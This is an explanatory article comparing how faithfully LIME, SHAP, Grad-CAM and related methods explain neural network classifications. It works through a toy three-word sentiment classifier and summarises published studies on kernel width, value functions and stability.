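# Are explanations of neural network decisions faithful? LIME, SHAP, saliency maps, attention and interpretable models compared

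## What would make an explanation of a network's decision faithful?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to show why a model produced a particular output. Much of it concerns neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, called weights, that nobody can read like rules. When a network turns down a loan application or marks an X-ray as diseased, an explanation method gives an account of which parts of the input the decision was based on, usually as a list of scored words or a coloured map laid over the image. This account is useful as evidence about the network only if it is accurate. Researchers call this accuracy faithfulness, and they have argued for years about how faithful the popular methods are.

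The law sometimes requires explanations to be faithful. A US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice giving the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender considered or scored. Part of the purpose is to deter discrimination. Otherwise, a lender whose model relied on a protected characteristic could give a harmless reason instead, and the applicant would not know.

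### Scores, gradients and attributions

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It computes an output score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The raw score, or logit, can be any real number, and a further step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With only two classes, a single score is enough, and its sign determines the class. For example, a review could be classified as positive if the score is above zero and negative if it is below. Explanation methods generally work on the score rather than the label, because a small change to the input changes the score but usually not the label.

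The gradient of the score is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. A pixel's slope is the rate at which the score would rise if that pixel became very slightly brighter and everything else stayed the same. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports that this ease of computation helped make gradient methods popular. But a slope describes only the effect of small changes, so it may not predict what happens to the score when the pixel goes black.

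Most of the methods in dispute produce a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) a number for its share in a single prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat this as a narrow problem within explanation, which also includes showing similar training examples or finding what would have had to differ for the decision to change. Many attribution methods divide up the difference between the score of the actual input and the score of a baseline, an input that represents "feature absent", such as an empty text or a black image. A large number can reveal something the user did not know to look for. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, give the example of a hiring model for which the word "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club" matters. This points to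 a possible bias without anyone having to collect data on the applicants' sex.

An attribution of this kind is local, which means it explains one prediction. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all inputs. A word that makes no difference to the prediction for almost every review may decide the prediction for one, so its importance can differ between the two kinds of explanation.

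Explanations can also be post-hoc or intrinsic. A post-hoc explanation is computed from a trained model without changing it. LIME (which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input), SHAP (which averages a feature's effect over combinations of the other features) and gradient saliency maps (heatmaps of how strongly the output responds to small changes in each input feature) are post-hoc methods. An intrinsic explanation is a part of the model used to make the prediction, such as the coefficients of a linear regression or the path an input follows through a decision tree.

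Researchers disagree about whether attention weights are faithful explanations. Each weight is a share between 0 and 1 that a network uses to average its internal representations of the words, so the weights do contribute to the prediction. But as Madsen and colleagues explain, in the classic attention models an earlier, opaque part of the network produces those representations and may already have mixed information from several words. A weight therefore gives a representation's exact share of the average, but may not show how much the corresponding word mattered. Some researchers, most prominently Cynthia Rudin, conclude from the difficulties of post-hoc methods that high-stakes decisions call for models built to be interpretable from the start.

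### Convincing is not the same as correct

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), drew a distinction that is central to this field. It separated plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction. An explanation can have either without the other. The paper gives the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation gives the model's actual grounds. If it is plausible but unfaithful, the judge is worse off than with an explanation that looks like nonsense, which the judge would at least have reason to doubt.

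An explanation can help people in their work without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their performance would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached any answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out human ratings as a measure of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

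Convolutional image classifiers turn a picture into a stack of small grids, called activation maps, each of which records where in the picture some visual pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that makes a heatmap from these grids. The method gives each grid one weight, the average gradient of the class score over that grid, then adds up the weighted grids, drops the negative values and stretches the result over the picture. Using a single weight per grid is a weakness because later layers of the network may use the top of a grid and ignore the bottom, but the weight applies to both.

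In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network that could not use the bottom of an image. They took a variant of VGG16, a standard image classifier, and permanently set to zero the connections that carried information from the lower part of the activation maps. The bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows of pixels, 24% of its area, therefore could not affect the output. The network still ranked the right class among its top five for 87.0% of test images, compared with 90.4% for an otherwise identical network without the mask. They then assembled 100 images that each showed two animals of the same kind, one in the bottom strip and one above it.

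We can tell that the correct heatmap is blank in the strip without judging the network's "reasoning". Grad-CAM's maps were not blank there. Taimeskhanov and colleagues divided the Euclidean norm of the heat in the strip by that of the whole map, and the ratio averaged 22.7%. Heat spread evenly over the entire picture would score about 49%, so Grad-CAM did favour the usable region, but a viewer who saw the second animal highlighted would naturally conclude that it had affected the decision. Six related methods also failed, with averages from 19.9% to 51.7%. Only HiResCAM, which keeps a separate weight for every cell of every grid, scored zero, but its maps were blank over 61% of the picture, including a good deal that the network did use.

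The experiment shows that a Grad-CAM heatmap can highlight an animal of the right species, and so look sensible, even when the pixels it highlights had no influence on the network's decision. Few networks have a dead strip, so the experiment doesn't measure how often Grad-CAM misleads in ordinary use.

### How faithful is faithful enough?

Jacovi and Goldberg think that collecting more such failures is mostly unproductive. An explanation approximates what the model does, so it loses information and must deviate from the model for some inputs. Anyone who looks for a counterexample to strict faithfulness will eventually find one, whatever the method. The *Grad-CAM* paper similarly remarks that a fully faithful explanation would be the entire description of the model, which for a deep network is no use to a human reader.

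So Jacovi and Goldberg would have researchers ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews, for example, but not for question answering. There is recent evidence that faithfulness varies with the model. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, trained a legal language model on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, with and without an extra training penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. The two versions classified equally well. In all five repetitions, however, the words that SHAP ranked highest were less able to reproduce the prediction by themselves in the version with the penalty. A method's faithfulness on one model may therefore be a poor predictor of its faithfulness on another, even when both models do the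 same task with the same accuracy.

If faithfulness is a matter of degree, imperfect explanations can also be defended. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares them to the idealised models used in science, which are strictly false but still give understanding, provided that their users know where and how they depart from the truth. The defence depends mostly on users having that knowledge. A physicist who neglects friction knows that she has done so, but someone with a Grad-CAM map of the masked network lacks comparable knowledge, because nothing in the map shows that the lower part is wrong.

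Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is hard to define partly because explanations do not come with a statement of what they mean. Suppose a method highlights two words in a review. A reader could take this to mean that deleting those words would change the prediction, or that the prediction would stay the same if everything else were deleted. One of these claims can be true while the other is false. A list of numbers is just as ambiguous, since it might be a forecast of how far the score would move or only a ranking. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of three published measures of faithfulness can rank a pair of explanations in opposite order. They conclude that researchers share one general requirement, that an explanation be accurate about the model's behaviour, and that any further requirements must depend on how the explanation will be used.

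Some newer definitions tie faithfulness to prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which is about language models' explanations of their own answers, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an attribution is faithful only relative to a named family of changes to the input or the model's internal states and a stated tolerance. The attribution's numbers must predict the effects of those changes to within the tolerance. The model must also have been trained on the altered states, so that the test does not depend on how it responds to unfamiliar ones.

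Both definitions replace the "reasoning process" in Jacovi and Goldberg's wording with something measurable. The drawback is that two networks can respond identically to every change in the family and still differ internally. This hardly matters to a loan applicant who wants to know what would have altered the outcome, but it matters more to an engineer who wants to repair the network.

### Faithful to the model, true of the world

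In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a very faithful explanation of a very accurate network is not necessarily a discovery about the disease or economy the network predicts. Accuracy means that the model's predictions match outcomes in the world, and faithfulness means that the explanation matches the model. Neither shows whether the model reaches its predictions through the same process that produces the outcomes.

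In a 2021 study, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images, but saliency maps highlighted the image edges and the laterality markers, the small letters that show which side of the body is which. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, which confirmed that the networks were using the markers. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so the markers correlated with the diagnosis, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance.

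Testing at new hospitals will not expose every such shortcut. Oh and Jin consider the way patients are positioned for the image, which might correlate with the disease in every population available for testing. A network that relies on positioning and one that relies on diseased tissue would then make the same predictions on all available data, so their accuracy would be identical. To tell them apart, researchers would have to alter the images deliberately or find a ward with one fixed positioning protocol, and either step requires knowledge of the disease that did not come from the network. Even a model whose outputs matched the real world on every possible input could reach them by a different mechanism, since many mechanisms produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

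The argument does not apply to prediction, and Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses for scientists to test by other means. For somebody auditing the network rather than studying the disease, the X-ray maps were a success because they exposed its reliance on a letter in the corner of the image. Grading explanations by how reasonable they look is therefore risky. A radiologist would presumably give a heatmap over that letter a poor rating, even though it faithfully showed what the network used.

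### A three-word example

With a real network nobody has the full list of reasons to compare an explanation against, so it helps to have a model small enough to read. Take the text "not good film" and a toy classifier of film reviews. Let n, g and m be 1 when the words "not", "good" and "film" are present and 0 when they are absent. The score is

f = 2g − 4ng

and a negative score means a negative review. "Good" by itself adds 2. When "not" is there as well, the product ng becomes 1 and takes away 4. The letter m does not occur in the formula. With three words there are eight possible subsets:

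| Words present | n | g | m | Score f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| good | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| film | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| not good | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| not film | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| good film | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| not good film | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The toy example is crude but plausible. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) uses negation as its example of an interaction that a sentiment network should have learned, an effect that "not" and "good" have together but neither has alone. *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) reports such a mechanism in a trained LSTM, an older type of network, for phrases like "isn't a bad film".

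This model can be described completely in one line, and that line is a fully faithful explanation of the kind that is out of reach for a deep network. A feature attribution, however, can give only three numbers, one per word. "Film" changes nothing in any row of the table, so 0 seems the only defensible value for it. The other two words are harder to score because their effects depend on the starting text. Deleting "not" from the full text raises the score from −2 to 2, and deleting "good" instead raises it from −2 to 0, which suggests that both words were lowering the score. But when the starting text is empty, adding "good" alone raises the score to 2, while adding "not" alone leaves it at 0.

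An explanation could then reasonably give "good" a positive number for its effect alone, a negative number because the text would have scored higher without it, or zero because the two effects cancel. It could reasonably give "not" −4, −2, or 0. Which three numbers would faithfully explain the score of −2?

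## What does a LIME explanation say about a model?

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME makes many copies of an input with different parts removed, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple formula that predicts those outputs from the parts left in. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Since LIME needs only inputs and outputs, it works on any classifier, including one whose weights nobody can inspect.

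The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the input with on/off features that a person can understand. In a text, each distinct word is a feature. In an image, a segmentation algorithm first groups similar neighbouring pixels into patches, called superpixels, and each patch is a feature.
2. Switch features off at random. LIME draws the number of features to remove, then draws which ones. It deletes words from a text and greys out patches of an image.
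3. Run the model on every altered copy and record the output, normally the probability of the class in question.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear formula to the recorded outputs, using these weights and at most K features.

Researchers call the fitted formula a surrogate model. Ribeiro and colleagues define the best surrogate h for an input x as the one that minimises

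L(f, h, πₓ) + Ω(h)

where f is the original model, L measures how badly h imitates f near x, and Ω penalises complexity. In their linear version Ω is zero if h uses at most K features and infinite if it uses more. L is the weighted squared error over all altered copies z:

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − h(z))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The weighting function πₓ is an exponential kernel of width σ applied to the distance D between a copy and the original. With a small σ only close copies count, and with a large σ they all count about equally. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so the algorithm picks them with Lasso, a kind of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero. It then fits the coefficients by least squares. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of Inception,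 a large image network, took about ten minutes.

### LIME on "not good film"

The toy classifier from the previous section, f = 2g − 4ng, has only eight possible inputs, so we can fit the surrogate to all of them instead of a random sample. Suppose first that all eight count equally. The four texts with "not" have an average score of −1 and the four without it have an average of 1, so "not" gets −2. The average is 0 with or without "good", and likewise for "film", so both get 0. The surrogate is

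h = 1 − 2n

The LIME explanation predicts −1 for the full text, but the model's score is −2. The explanation's R², the share of the variation in the scores that it reproduces, is 0.5. "Good" gets a weight of 0 because its effects with and without "not" are opposite and cancel out. The 0 does not mean that the model ignores "good", since every text without that word scores zero.

The surrogate's coefficients depend on the kernel width σ. If D is the Euclidean distance between on/off lists, D² is the number of missing words, so each missing word multiplies a text's weight by r = exp(−1/σ²). Solving the weighted fit gives −4/(1 + r) for "not", 2 − 4/(1 + r) for "good" and 0 for "film". With σ = 1 these are −2.92, −0.92 and 0. As σ shrinks towards zero, they approach the leave-one-out values of −4, −2 and 0, each of which is the full text's score minus the score with only that word removed. In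 that limit, the surrogate is 4 − 4n − 2g. It agrees with the model on the full text and on the three texts that lack one word, but it predicts 4 for the empty text, which the model scores at 0.

All of these are correct least-squares solutions for the same prediction. The wide kernel gives a word's average effect over all fragments of the text, while the narrow one gives the effect of deleting that word from the full text. The user decides what "local" means by choosing σ. Sarpong and Commey count this among the hidden choices in attribution methods that studies should report.

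### What the numbers converge to

A review with 30 distinct words has more than a billion subsets, so LIME has to sample them, and its coefficients change a little with each sample. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, proved that with enough samples the coefficients settle on fixed values, which depend only on the model, the text and the settings. The guarantee is very weak, because the number of samples it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and increases extremely fast as the kernel narrows. In practice, though, the default 5,000 samples were enough for the coefficients to closely match the values predicted by the theory in 100 runs on a linear model and a text of 29 distinct words.

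For a long text and a very wide kernel, the limit of a word's coefficient is proportional to the model's average output over all altered texts that keep the word, minus the typical average for texts that keep some other word. A word therefore scores high if the output tends to be higher when it is kept than when other words are. LIME is equally likely to delete any number of words, from one to the whole text, so a typical altered text in this average has lost about half its words.

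Mardaoui and Garreau also found that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. If a model only checks whether several words are all present, those words get large coefficients, and with a wide kernel the coefficients of all other words shrink in proportion to the length of the text.

For a text of only three words, however, the exact version of their formula gives an odd result. With the default sampling and kernel width, it assigns −2.34 to "not", −0.34 to "good" and +0.70 to "film", which the model never uses. This happens because, in Mardaoui and Garreau's account of the default implementation, LIME removes at least one word from every copy. A copy that contains "film" therefore cannot contain both "not" and "good", the only combination with a negative score, so the linear fit gives "film" a positive weight.

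| Texts used for the fit | "not" | "good" | "film" | Surrogate's score for the full text (model: −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight, equal weights | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| All eight, σ = 1 | −2.92 | −0.92 | 0 | −1.71 |
| All eight, σ close to 0 | −4 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Default text sampling and kernel | −2.34 | −0.34 | +0.70 | −0.66 |

More samples would not help, because the estimate converges to +0.70. The effect should be much smaller in a full-length review, but it is a reason to distrust LIME on very short texts.

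For tables of numbers, LIME usually splits each column into four ranges at the quartiles. A feature is "on" when a sampled value falls in the same range as the original value. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked out the coefficients that a slightly modified version of this procedure converges to when the model is linear. Each coefficient is proportional to the model's slope for that column, so a column the model doesn't use gets zero, as one would hope. But the factor of proportionality differs between columns and depends on the kernel width. They tested a model that added ten times one column, subtracted ten times another and ignored the remaining eight. At a width of 1, the two columns it used got 11.4 and −4.1, although their slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, the second column's coefficient disappeared but the first's did not.

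For a linear model, each coefficient measures the difference between the weighted averages of the model's output inside and outside the original's range. If the range lies in the middle of the column, there are lower values on one side and higher values on the other, and at some kernel width the two averages can be equal, so the coefficient disappears. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the size of a coefficient. In a second paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), they analysed the default implementation and again found sensible coefficients for linear models, but misleading artefacts for models that cut the input space into boxes, such as decision trees.

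Other researchers have worked out limits for images and for a simple attention model (*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, 2024). According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), a patch's coefficient is close to the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients when the model's output varies smoothly. A pixel's integrated gradient is a score that adds up the model's slopes along the path from a reference image to the real one.

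### Does LIME find the features a model uses?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the words a model uses, on models for which they already knew those words. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on 1,600 of 2,000 book reviews and 1,600 of 2,000 DVD reviews, limiting each model to ten words for any one review. Explanations were also limited to ten words. They scored each explanation method by recall, the fraction of the words the model used that appeared in the explanation, averaged over the 400 test reviews in each set. With 15,000 samples per explanation, LIME's recall was over 90% for both kinds of model on both sets of reviews.

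One rival method removed words one at a time, each time choosing the one that contributed most to the predicted class. It did much worse on decision trees than on logistic regression, because removing a single word often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged. LIME removes many words at once, which gives it an advantage when several parts of a text are each enough to produce the same prediction.

The result is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant words in a sparse model. Recall does not test the signs or sizes of the coefficients, though, and those are the problem in the toy example. The models were also not neural networks that combine hundreds of words. The paper's better-known experiment, in which a classifier used snow to distinguish wolves from huskies, tested whether people notice a bad model rather than whether LIME's numbers are accurate.

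The main limit of LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged, is that a model may have no faithful linear explanation if it is highly non-linear even in the neighbourhood of the prediction. The on/off features can also be inadequate. Their example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A list of present and absent patches can't express the reason for that label, because the tone is a property of the whole image.

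They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the sampled copies and showing this to the user. That would help in the toy example with equal weights, where an R² of 0.5 indicates a poor fit. But the user cannot choose a neighbourhood from R², because as the kernel narrows, the weighted fit becomes almost perfect while the coefficient of "not" doubles. R² also may not reflect changes in the explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which changing how one numerical feature was represented changed LIME's attributions while the surrogate's R² stayed essentially constant.

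### Different runs, different explanations

In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested LIME on data they had generated with eight features. A decision tree split the data into six regions, and in each region three of the features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data, picked one point per region, ran LIME on each point 100 times and recorded the three features it ranked highest in each run. The top three varied from run to run. In three of the regions, LIME also tended to pick the features that separated the regions from each other and miss the ones that determined the label inside the region.

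For a point in one of those regions, Zhang and colleagues then drew the samples from a range ten times narrower, and LIME recovered the three local features. The first explanation therefore described, at least partly, the model's behavior over a wider area. When samples cross the borders between regions, the features that define those borders do affect the output. However, the "right" features here are those that generated the data, and a random forest may have learned to use others. *Regional Explanations* (2026) nevertheless reports the same difficulty with a model made of separate pieces, and adds that LIME's usual sampling ignores dependencies between features.

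LIME isn't always unstable. Zhang and colleagues trained another random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend. Over 50 runs, LIME consistently chose the same five features, among them race and age, for both defendants they examined. But a repeatable explanation can still be wrong. With enough samples, for example, every run on "not good film" would give "film" the same +0.70.

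A related worry is that small changes to the input might change the explanation. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in an audit of food-security models for Madagascar, added slight noise to 30 test records. LIME's robustness was between about 0.66 and 0.76, on a scale where 1 means the explanation did not change. The dataset had only 253 records, and the score mixes the effect of the noise with LIME's own randomness, which would have changed the numbers somewhat even for an unchanged record. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* deals with this by rerunning LIME with different random seeds to establish a noise floor. Such a check may not need many runs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that its stability estimates for LIME depended little on the number of runs, although using five runs slightly distorted the results on one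 dataset.

Changing LIME's kernel width can reverse the sign of a word's coefficient. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the coefficient for "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and they knew of no principled way to choose a width.

For images, the segmentation also matters. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. They reran LIME with different random samples and measured how similarly the runs ranked the regions, on a scale where 1 means an identical order. They compared two standard superpixel algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC, with a plain grid and with boxes around text found by character-recognition software.

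| Regions | Agreement between runs | Surrogate R² |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |

The grid was the most stable, presumably in large part because it has only 16 regions and so 16 coefficients to estimate. But the text boxes did better on a test of faithfulness. When Telnoff and colleagues blacked out regions in order of importance, the network's confidence fell faster with the text boxes than with the grid. A better fit doesn't guarantee stability either, since Quickshift had a higher R² than SLIC but much lower agreement between runs.

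The choice of regions could also hide a shortcut. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes specific to their type, and earlier studies had found that covering the codes made networks less accurate. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region in 15. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other 10 was about 39. An auditor using standard superpixels such as SLIC's could therefore easily overlook a code that another segmentation ranks first. The comparison doesn't show how often text boxes miss a code that SLIC would find, because Telnoff and colleagues chose the 15 documents based on the text-box results.

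### Attempts to repair LIME

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) catalogues nearly fifty variants of LIME. Some address the randomness of the sampling. S-LIME estimates how many samples a stable explanation needs, DLIME replaces random copies with similar records from the training data, and BayLIME can combine the samples with prior knowledge in a Bayesian regression. Others try to draw more realistic copies, or replace the linear surrogate with a quadratic formula or a tree. *Green LIME* (2025) plans its sampling using the statistical design of experiments.

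It is hard to tell which variants are improvements, because Knab and colleagues found no public code for half of them, and many papers had compared their variant only with the original LIME. The variants also address different problems. Removing the randomness makes the explanation repeatable but doesn't change the values it converges to, so "film" would still get +0.70. A richer surrogate can change those values. If the surrogate for the toy model could include the product of "not" and "good", it would reproduce 2g − 4ng exactly at any kernel width, but the explanation would no longer be one number per word. Anchors, a later method from the inventors of LIME, replaces coefficients with rules, such as "not" and "good" together indicating a negative review.

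Choosing the kernel width remains a problem. OptiLIME does it automatically by trading stability against fit, but a stable and well-fitting surrogate may still describe a larger neighbourhood than the user intended. People who need LIME usually don't know the shape of the model. *Green LIME* notes that a strongly curved model calls for a narrow kernel, and that setting a reasonable width without knowing the model's shape is difficult or even impossible.

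## What does a SHAP value measure?

LIME users must choose a kernel width, and their choice can reverse the sign of a word's coefficient. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee proposed replacing that choice with a rule from game theory. Their method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), treats an input's features as players who jointly produce the model's output, and divides the output among them with a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. A feature's SHAP value is the change in the output when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

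### Averaging over orders of arrival

The SHAP values for "not good film" under the toy classifier, f = 2g − 4ng, come from adding the words to an empty text one by one, in every possible order, and averaging each word's effect on the score. "Film" never changes the score, so its SHAP value is 0 and only the order of the other two words matters. If "not" is added before "good", it changes nothing, and "good" then lowers the score from 0 to −2. If "good" is added before "not", it raises the score to 2, and "not" then lowers it to −2. Each case occurs in three of the six possible orders. The SHAP value of "not" is therefore the average of 0 and −4, which is −2, and that of "good" is the average of −2 and 2, which is 0.

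For M features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value function v gives the model's output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three words, a given word comes first in a third of the orders, last in a third, and second, after one particular other word, in a sixth.

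The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so an exact calculation is impractical for a full-length review. Some models allow an exact shortcut. In a linear model with independent features, for example, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its actual and average values. Deep networks generally have no such shortcut.

### What the axioms settle

Lundberg and Lee justified the formula by three properties:

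- **Local accuracy:** the SHAP values and the starting output v(∅) add up to the model's output for the input.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that a feature's effect grows or stays the same, whatever other features are present, its value must not fall.

Lundberg and Lee claimed that among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME lacks local accuracy, so its default surrogate could score "not good film" at −0.66 instead of −2.

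Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) showed in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that these three properties do not uniquely determine the Shapley value. A method that always adds the words in the order "not", "good", "film", without averaging, also satisfies them, and it gives the values 0, −2 and 0 in the toy example. Ruling it out also requires symmetry, which means that two features with interchangeable roles get equal values. This is easy to repair, since the standard axioms for the Shapley value include symmetry.

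A user study by Lundberg and Lee suggests that people find the resulting division natural. Participants were told about a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. They then divided a score of 2 between the two symptoms. SHAP gives each symptom 1, because a symptom adds 5 to the score if it is counted first and −3 if it is counted second. The participants' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, an earlier method for neural networks. But the participants knew the rule that produced the score, so the study tested how people divide credit, not whether SHAP can uncover an unknown rule.

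The axioms also don't specify the value function v. A network trained on complete texts has no output for "the text contains 'good', and the other words are unknown". Someone has to define v for such cases, and the uniqueness theorem holds for any definition they choose.

### How KernelSHAP estimates the values

Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if it uses a particular set of weights. Their method, KernelSHAP, gives a copy of the input with s of its M features present the weight

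(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from M. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full input, which forces the linear formula to match the model exactly on both.

In the three-word example, the other six texts each get a weight of 1/3. The regression returns −2, 0 and 0 with an intercept of 0. LIME with equal weights gave the same three coefficients but an intercept of 1, so it predicted −1 for the full text. The KernelSHAP formula correctly predicts −2. Local accuracy guarantees a correct prediction only for the full input, and the formula is still wrong for four of the eight texts, including "good", which it scores at 0 although the model scores it at 2.

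For longer texts, LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original, while KernelSHAP gives nearly empty copies as much weight as nearly complete ones. In a 30-word text, KernelSHAP gives a copy that keeps one word a weight of 1/30, and a copy that keeps 15 words a weight of less than a billionth. In practice, KernelSHAP samples copies instead of listing them all. In tests on two decision trees, it needed fewer runs of the model than earlier sampling methods to reach similar accuracy.

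### Three ways to leave a word out

Sarpong and Commey list three common value functions. The baseline version replaces the unknown features with fixed values, such as those of the empty text. The interventional version replaces them with values drawn from background data, ignoring any connection to the known features. The conditional version, which some papers call observational, averages the output over only the background inputs that match the known features.

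Suppose that in the background texts each of the three words has a probability of one half. "Film" occurs exactly when "not" does, and "good" is independent of both. The value functions are then:

| Known words | Empty-text baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| good | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| film | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| not good | −2 | −2 | −2 |
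| not film | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| good film | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| not good film | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Putting each column into the Shapley formula gives three explanations of the same score:

| Value function | "not" | "good" | "film" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-text baseline | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Interventional | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −2 |
| Conditional | −2/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 | −2 |

The conditional version gives "film" a third of the score, although the letter m does not appear in the model's formula. Every background text that contains "film" also contains "not", so learning that a text contains "film" lowers the expected score from 0 to −1. Whichever of the two words is added first gets credit for the whole effect, and the other adds nothing. The conditional values correctly describe what an observer can learn about the score from each word, but not which words the model used.

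Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. But KernelSHAP effectively computes the interventional version, because it fills in missing features as if they were independent of the known ones, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). With the background texts above, KernelSHAP would give "film" 0, while the definition it is meant to approximate gives −2/3.

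### The dispute over correlated features

Sundararajan and Najmi concluded that the uniqueness theorem means little when there are so many ways to apply it. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten columns, but the conditional version gave non-zero values to the other seven. In a fairness audit, such values could wrongly suggest that a model uses a protected characteristic.

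The conditional version also works poorly when the data are sparse. If every number in a patient's record is unique in the dataset, any one of them is enough to identify the patient, so whichever feature is added first gets all the credit. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets the same value, whatever the model does. Averaging over similar patients helps, but it isn't clear how similar they should be.

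Sundararajan and Najmi recommend the baseline version, which always assigns zero to features the model doesn't use, and prove a uniqueness theorem for it that refers to the model itself. The user still has to pick a baseline, which Sundararajan and Najmi regard as useful flexibility. For example, the baseline for a rejected loan applicant could have the applicant's own age, so that the explanation gives credit only to things the applicant can change.

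Kumar and colleagues describe the choice between the interventional and conditional versions as a catch-22. The interventional version runs the model on impossible inputs. If one column of a table is the product of two others, replacing only the product creates a record that breaks this rule. The training data contained no such records, but the model's output for them still affects the explanation. In the toy example, the text "good film" stands in for such a record, since it never occurs in the background texts.

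The conditional version avoids impossible inputs, but its values depend on which features the user lists. If "film" is dropped from the explanation of "not good film" without changing the model, the conditional values become −1.5 for "not" and −0.5 for "good". The value of "good" has changed, and the value of "not" is now larger in magnitude than the old values of "not" and "film" combined. Kumar and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever one feature duplicates another. Two auditors could therefore report different values for the same model if only one of them lists the duplicate.

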